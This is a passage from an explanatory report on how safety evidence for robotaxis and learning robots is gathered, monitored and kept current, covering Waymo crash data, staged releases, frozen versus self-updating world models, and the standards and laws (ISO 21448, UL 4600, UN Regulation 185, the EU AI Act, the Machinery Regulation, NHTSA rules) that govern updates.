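The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the intervals don't account for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, presents an earlier version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles.

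The 68% reduction in crashes mentioned earlier comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Its independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that the result varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both can be right. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, which is close to Waymo's result.

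Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that "safer than a human driver" is too simple a test. One concern is that a technology could reduce total harm while transferring risk to a particular group. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so there is no sign of such a transfer to them. Koopman and Widen also question whether the human baseline is comparable. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

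The record also combines many software releases. Suppose Waymo's cars had caused 0.6 injury crashes per million miles until March, and a bad release then doubled the rate for three months. The overall reduction would fall only from 84% to 81%. Waymo could detect the change by looking at that quarter alone, which would have about 60 injury crashes instead of 30. But it couldn't detect a doubling of crashes with serious or fatal injuries, because at the average rate it would expect only about one every six months.

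### What past miles imply about new conditions

An average crash rate depends on the mix of conditions in which the cars drove. If wᵢ is the share of miles in condition i and rᵢ is the crash rate there, the average is

R = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

The average injury reduction applies to a new city only if the mix of crash types and the crash rates are similar. Waymo's reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco. It also varies by crash type, from 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections to only 48% for front-to-rear injury crashes. If human injury crashes in a city were split equally between these two types, the same performance would give a 72% reduction.

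The record provides no direct evidence about driving in snow, because the five areas get little of it. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones. Even if freeways were included, most of those entries would not have raised the crash rate, because a car that drives through a closure without hitting anything only adds crash-free miles.

Rare events are even harder to assess. Suppose a danger occurs on average once per billion miles and the cars always crash when they meet it. They would have a 76% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without meeting it. The fleet of 4,000 cars would meet it about once every five years, but a fleet ten times larger would meet it about every six months. A good average safety record is strong evidence that the cars handle common dangers well, but it can't rule out a rare danger that always makes them crash.

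### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Waymo uses one to decide whether a release is ready, and later uses its crash record to check whether the process worked. In its *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), the engineering company HORIBA MIRA says that after approval, monitoring should check the assumptions in the safety case, and engineers should then correct problems and propose changes.

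In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Jie Zou (2026) of the University of York argues that a good world model doesn't replace this work because prediction is different from assurance. Prediction concerns what is likely to happen next, while assurance concerns whether there are good reasons to believe that the system will remain safe, even if conditions change or an assumption fails. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in fog, but an engineer also needs to know what happens to a particular car's safety when fog reduces what its cameras can detect.

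The contrast is less sharp for world models that predict the effects of actions, because they can be used to answer some "what if" questions, though usually only about the robot's own actions. Even if a model perfectly predicts that the car will pass a cyclist with 60 centimetres to spare, someone still has to determine whether that is enough.

Engineers can make a safety case easier to update by connecting each assumption to something they can measure. The limits in this table are only examples.

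| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes provide at least 90% of their original force | Deceleration in ordinary stops | Below 90% on three dry days | Lower the car's top speed and inspect it |
| At most 3% of unusual encounters are of a new kind | Share of new kinds each month | Above 5% | Review the training data and operating limits |
| Remote staff answer within ten seconds | Longest waits each hour | More than 1% over ten seconds | Send some cars to park |
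| The monitor prevents 75% of the controller's crashes | Simulated tests of each release | Below 75% | Block the release |

Crashes are a lagging indicator, because they reveal a problem only after it has done harm. Leading indicators, such as near misses, can warn of problems earlier, but only if they rise with the risk of serious accidents. For example, a car could reduce its near misses by braking more gently and still become worse at avoiding children.

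The limits used to count failures also have to stay fixed when operating practice changes. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a system that is supposed to switch off its learned perception when its position deviates too far. If operators allow a larger deviation, they should keep counting failures against the original limit. Otherwise some failures would no longer be counted, and the system could drift from its safety case unnoticed.

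Detailed logs are essential for judging whether safety evidence is still valid. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that even deliberately cautious calculations can be dangerously optimistic if the logs omit the type of failure. For example, four errors by an emergency-braking monitor could be four unnecessary stops or four missed pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version, input and operating conditions for each decision. If the monitor intervenes, engineers must also simulate what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary.

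Past failures can become regression tests that every later release must pass. Waymo's 16 known entries into freeway construction zones would be an obvious set. But passing all 16 would show, with 95% confidence, only that a release fails in fewer than about 17% of similar cases. It wouldn't show even that if engineers had used the same cases to fix the software. Regression tests are good at catching old faults that return, but engineers need new variations of those cases to find out whether a fix works more generally.

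### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a few cars receive new software before the rest. If 40 of the 4,000 cars use it for a week, they drive about 38,000 miles. If the old version has one near miss per 1,000 miles, the developer would expect about 38 that week and could easily detect a doubling. If the release is faulty, the public is exposed to only a hundredth as many dangerous miles as in a full release. But 38,000 miles provide almost no direct evidence about serious injuries, so the developer has to keep monitoring as the release expands.

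Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow. If an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that a system has no dangerous design fault, a period of operation without accidents supports about 95% confidence that the next five times as much operation will also be accident-free. A fleet of fixed size with two accident-free months could therefore operate for ten more. If the developer adds cars at a constant rate, one accident-free year covers only about the next year and a half, because the fleet drives more each month.

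This method works best for simple systems, such as a driverless truck in a mine, because it would be hard to justify 90% confidence that a robotaxi has no dangerous fault. It also assumes that the chance of an accident stays the same, so developers have to restart the calculation after a major update unless they can carry over the old evidence.

If a new release causes a problem, the developer can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback. But if the roads or the brakes have changed, the old software may be no safer, and the developer has to restrict where and how the cars drive, as Waymo did after its cars entered construction zones.

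### Frozen releases and on-board learning

A developer can freeze the world model between reviewed releases or let each robot keep learning on its own. The table compares these options for the fleet of 4,000 cars.

| | Frozen between releases | Each car keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Different models in use | One, or two during a staged release | Up to 4,000 |
| Miles per model in three months | 50 million | 12,500 |
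| Bound supported if no serious event occurs | 6 per 100 million miles | 24,000 per 100 million miles |
| Response to one car's worn brakes | At the next release, if at all | After a few stops |
| Reach of one bad update | The whole fleet | One car |
| Record needed to investigate a crash | The release | That car's weights at the time |

The figures for learning cars are optimistic because they are based on each car's model staying the same for three months. If the models update every night, each version drives about 137 miles, and the fleet produces nearly 1.5 million versions a year, which no road test could evaluate separately. Wang and colleagues also warn that errors can persist through updates, so a car that learns from a faulty sensor may keep the resulting errors after a mechanic replaces the sensor.

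However, on-board learning has advantages. A frozen model can become dangerous before the next release, especially if one car's condition differs from the rest of the fleet's. Models that learn separately are also less likely to make the same new mistake on the same day.

Testers could evaluate the learning process by sampling its results. If they choose 300 of the 4,000 models at random and all 300 pass a set of simulated emergencies, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the fleet's models would fail. That still allows for nearly 40 dangerous cars, and the result applies only to the models as they were on the day of the test. Running the tests on every car before it adopts an update would be better, but the test set would still have to include the kinds of emergencies that the update had made the model worse at handling.

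Given this evidence, freezing the weights is the better default for a large fleet on public roads. Cars can still infer their own braking force or the grip of the road, within limits that engineers have tested. They can also record what they would have learned and send it to the developer, who tests the combined changes before the next release. If a car's brakes fall outside the tested range, the car should slow down and return to the depot, because nobody has evidence about how the model performs outside that range.

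## What standards and regulators require of systems that change

Suppose one company sends every car in its robotaxi fleet a retrained world model once a month. Another company sells a warehouse robot that adjusts its world model after every action and keeps the changes. If the robot acts every five seconds for 16 hours a day, its model changes 11,520 times daily. Assessors examined one version of each system before it went into service. The applicable standards and laws determine what has to happen when the software or the surroundings change. Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

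### Standards for monitoring and updates

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a working camera system that fails to recognise a road worker in fog. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from such "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022). The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car drives. They use analysis and testing to discover unknown ones, which they can then treat the same way. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024 Review* describes this as accumulating knowledge to make the set of unknown unsafe scenarios as small as possible.

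That set can grow again after release. A new type of delivery robot creates scenarios that nobody has analysed, and a retrained model may mishandle a junction that the old model handled well. ISO 21448 therefore has a clause on the operation phase, which includes topics to observe and a process for evaluating and resolving problems. A robotaxi company that follows the standard would look for new hazards and repeat the affected analysis for each monthly model. But no main clause is devoted to a car that retrains itself between releases.

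UL 4600 requires a safety case. Its third edition, from March 2023, covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A company could therefore also apply it to the warehouse robot. UL explains that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Developers attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case. If the robot's case claims that it stops within 70 centimetres and measured stops start to exceed that, the claim no longer holds, whether the cause is a software update or an oily floor. Indicators can therefore detect the effects of changes in both the software and the environment, but the developer chooses them and can miss a danger that none of them measures.

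ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles. ISO (2024) lists it as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It treats a dataset as having its own life cycle, from requirements and collection to verification and maintenance. When the robotaxi company adds a month of recordings, it should therefore check the new data as well as the new model. A car that learned on board would collect its own training data, and nobody would review that data before the model changed. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* reports that the specification also calls for safety monitoring during operation and controlled over-the-air updates.

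*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, an April 2026 paper, argues that ISO 21448 and the older functional-safety standard ISO 26262 are insufficient for highly automated vehicles and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 help fill the gap.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The vote did not complete the legal process. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party to the agreement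 behind the regulation, but it has joined the agreement that covers a sister text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which summarises UN working papers, Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring. The safety management system must cover the whole life cycle and undergo audits (UN News, 2026). The draft companion text requires manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A change in the surroundings that causes such an occurrence can therefore lead to a report even if the software hasn't changed.

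Reporting doesn't always lead to a fix. A proposed addition to the regulation's guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but not necessarily take corrective action each time. That is reasonable if a falling branch hits a car, but the manufacturer still has to tell rare events from lasting changes.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to determine whether a software update affects an approved system. If it does, they must involve the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. The monthly robotaxi model would probably count as such an update, since it changes how the car drives. A UN working paper on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that retraining produces a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again before a controlled update under Regulation 156.

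The same paper states that regulated automotive safety systems don't learn incrementally in the field, which is a description of current practice rather than a ban. Regulation 156 is about update packages that a manufacturer prepares and distributes, so it is unclear how it would apply to a car that changes its own model weights.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts who will revise Regulation 185 will consider these questions in the second phase of their work, which includes "system updates and thresholds", "software parameter adaptation" and systems in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. Their first meeting starts on 7 December 2026 and their draft proposals are due by January 2029, a period in which the robotaxi company would release about 25 monthly models.

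Some of the early proposals bear directly on problems that fleets have already had:

- The Netherlands proposes auditing how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, which would avoid the need to approve every model update again.
- The European Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, which could have helped in the San Francisco power cut.
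- The UK suggests possible requirements for what a car does when it expects remote support and doesn't receive it.

The Commission also presented research on leading indicators of crashes, using recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results support monitoring leading indicators as well as crashes. But the recordings are of human drivers, and neither measure would detect a robotaxi driving at a steady speed through an empty, closed lane.

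The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require a safety management system and require data from use to be reported to the authorities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment.

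This rule doesn't apply directly to the robotaxi or the warehouse robot. The Act divides product laws into two groups, and only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 43, apply to products in the second group. Cars were in that group from the start, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery there on 27 July 2026.

A surgical robot would still come under Article 43(4), because medical devices remain in the first group. It is unclear how the AI Act's assessment rules fit with medical-device law when a device keeps learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*. The main requirements for high-risk AI in first-group products apply from 2 August 2028, and systems already on the market by then generally come under the Act only if their designs later change significantly. If a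 hospital buys a learning surgical robot in July 2028, lawyers may have to decide whether what it learns afterwards is a change in its design.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect certain articles of the AI Act, including those on risk management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Article 43 is not among them, so the Commission need not copy its exemption for planned changes. The article on technical documentation, which has providers describe those changes, is included. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

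### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a machine-learning system with such behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine may not change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. It must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the company must keep that data for a year.

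Whether the warehouse robot needs the independent assessment therefore depends on what its world model does. If the model predicts where workers will walk and decides when the robot must stop, it performs a safety function, and the assessor has to consider everything it could learn. If the model only chooses routes, and a fixed laser scanner stops the robot whenever someone comes within a set distance, nothing the model learns can switch off the protective stop.

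The second design is much easier to assess, but a changing environment is still a problem. If the brakes wear, the robot may no longer stop in time because the scanner still triggers at the same distance. The world model may detect the longer stops and adapt its routes, but that doesn't change the scanner's trigger distance. Engineers can have the robot slow down and request maintenance when its measured stopping distance exceeds the limit in the risk assessment.

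The regulation also has its own definition of a substantial modification: a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain additional protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. It is less clear who that is when the robot made the change itself, because the warehouse operator may only have kept it running.

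### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates crashes and defects afterwards. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before companies sell or deploy them, so the robotaxi company can send out its monthly model without a new federal assessment. The company has to report the update only in some cases, mainly when the update fixes a safety defect.

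Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The June 2025 version gave them five days to report the most serious crashes and required monthly reports of many others. The order covers only crashes, so it doesn't apply when a robotaxi drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. Such behaviour can still amount to a defect, as Waymo's recalls for construction zones show.

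Once a manufacturer determines that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to notify NHTSA, and it must offer a free remedy. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy can be an over-the-air software update. The manufacturer must still file a recall if the update corrects a safety defect, but not if it is a voluntary improvement. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it updated its driver-assistance software to detect emergency vehicles' lights.

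The federal recall system depends on a company being able to identify which vehicles have a defect and which have received the remedy. In a centrally updated fleet, the software version number shows this. If 4,000 cars learned separately, a dangerous behaviour might arise in 40 of them, and no version number would identify which ones. Later learning could also undo the remedy. The federal recall rules have no special procedure for either case.

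States can impose their own limits, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. NHTSA is preparing new voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include chapters on work zones, safety cases, remote assistance and continuous safety monitoring, and comments are open until 31 July 2027.

NHTSA's vehicle rules don't cover the warehouse robot. An employer must report a worker's death to OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24 hours. Neither reporting duty requires an assessment when the robot's model changes.

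The table applies the main texts to both systems. The entries for Regulation 185 assume that it takes effect.

| Text | Monthly robotaxi update | Warehouse robot's own updates | Change in the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | Repeat the affected analysis and tests | Outside its scope | Monitor and resolve new hazards |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Revise the safety case where needed | Keep the safety case valid | Investigate if an indicator crosses its limit |
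| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Check new data and control the update | Outside its scope | Monitor data from operation |
| UN Regulations 185 and 156 | New assessment; involve the authority if the approval is affected | Outside their scope | Report critical and significant occurrences |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Does not apply directly | Does not apply directly | No rule for either system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Does not apply | No new assessment within planned limits; hazardous changes forbidden | Correct the machine and inform authorities if it presents a risk |
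| US federal rules | No advance assessment; recall report if it remedies a safety defect | No assessment; employers report serious injuries | Report crashes; recall if there is a safety defect |

### Approving changes before they happen

Article 43(4), the Machinery Regulation's definition and the Dutch proposal all allow some changes without a new approval, and US medical-device law is similar. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes the intended changes, their risks and how it will test them. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application.

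The main advantage of letting developers release new models immediately is that they can correct known faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes one injury per 10 million miles in a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year. If every new model needs a three-month assessment, the fault will cause about five more injuries during the delay. Without the assessment, the developer could release the correction immediately, but a bad release would cause, say, one additional injury per million miles. If the developer took a month to detect the problem and withdraw the release, it would cause about 17 additional injuries.

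Immediate release then causes fewer injuries on average if the chance of a bad release is below about 30%, even if the three-month assessment would have caught every bad one. But if the developer takes a year to notice a bad release, it causes 200 injuries and the limit falls to 2.5%. The case for advance approval therefore depends heavily on how quickly monitoring detects a bad update. Monitoring is weakest for rare, severe failures, which may not appear in the data for years.

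Speed also matters less if the company can avoid the danger while it waits. Waymo restricted freeway driving before it had corrected its software for construction zones. A company that does this loses business during the assessment but doesn't keep exposing people to the known fault.

The harder objection is that the developer has to bound in advance what the system will learn. This is feasible for a few physical quantities. Suppose the warehouse robot infers the friction coefficient of the floor, μ, and its plan allows values from 0.3 to 0.8. With full braking from a speed v, it stops within

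d = v² / (2μg)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the distance is 25 centimetres on the best floor and 68 centimetres on the worst. An assessor can test both ends of the range and require a protective distance based on the worst floor, so that the robot remains safe if it overestimates the friction. If it infers a value of 0.2, it is outside the plan. It should then slow to about 1.6 metres per second, which keeps the stopping distance at 68 centimetres, and call for help.

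No comparable range exists for millions of network weights. An update can also worsen predictions for situations its data don't cover, as it did for Williams and colleagues' model car. The developer can instead ask the assessor to approve a procedure, such as a set of tests that every update must pass. If the warehouse robot updated its weights between actions, it would have only five seconds to complete those tests. It would be more practical to collect the day's experience, test one combined update overnight and adopt it in the morning if it passes. The robot would still adjust its friction estimate immediately after an oil spill, but its weights would change at most once a day.

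The procedure also needs a fixed reference model. If each monthly robotaxi update may lower the pedestrian detection rate by up to 0.1 percentage points, the rate could fall by 3.6 points over three years without any update breaking the rule. Comparing every model with the one the assessor originally approved prevents this, provided that the tests still represent the roads where the cars drive.

An approval could also set different rules for changes that restrict what a system may do and changes that expand it. A car that detects weak brakes should be free to lower its top speed immediately, because waiting for permission would prolong the danger. If its updated model later predicts that a higher speed is safe, the developer should have to show that the prediction is right before the car exceeds the limit the assessor approved. Restrictions still need testing, because slowing down suddenly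 on a freeway can also be dangerous.
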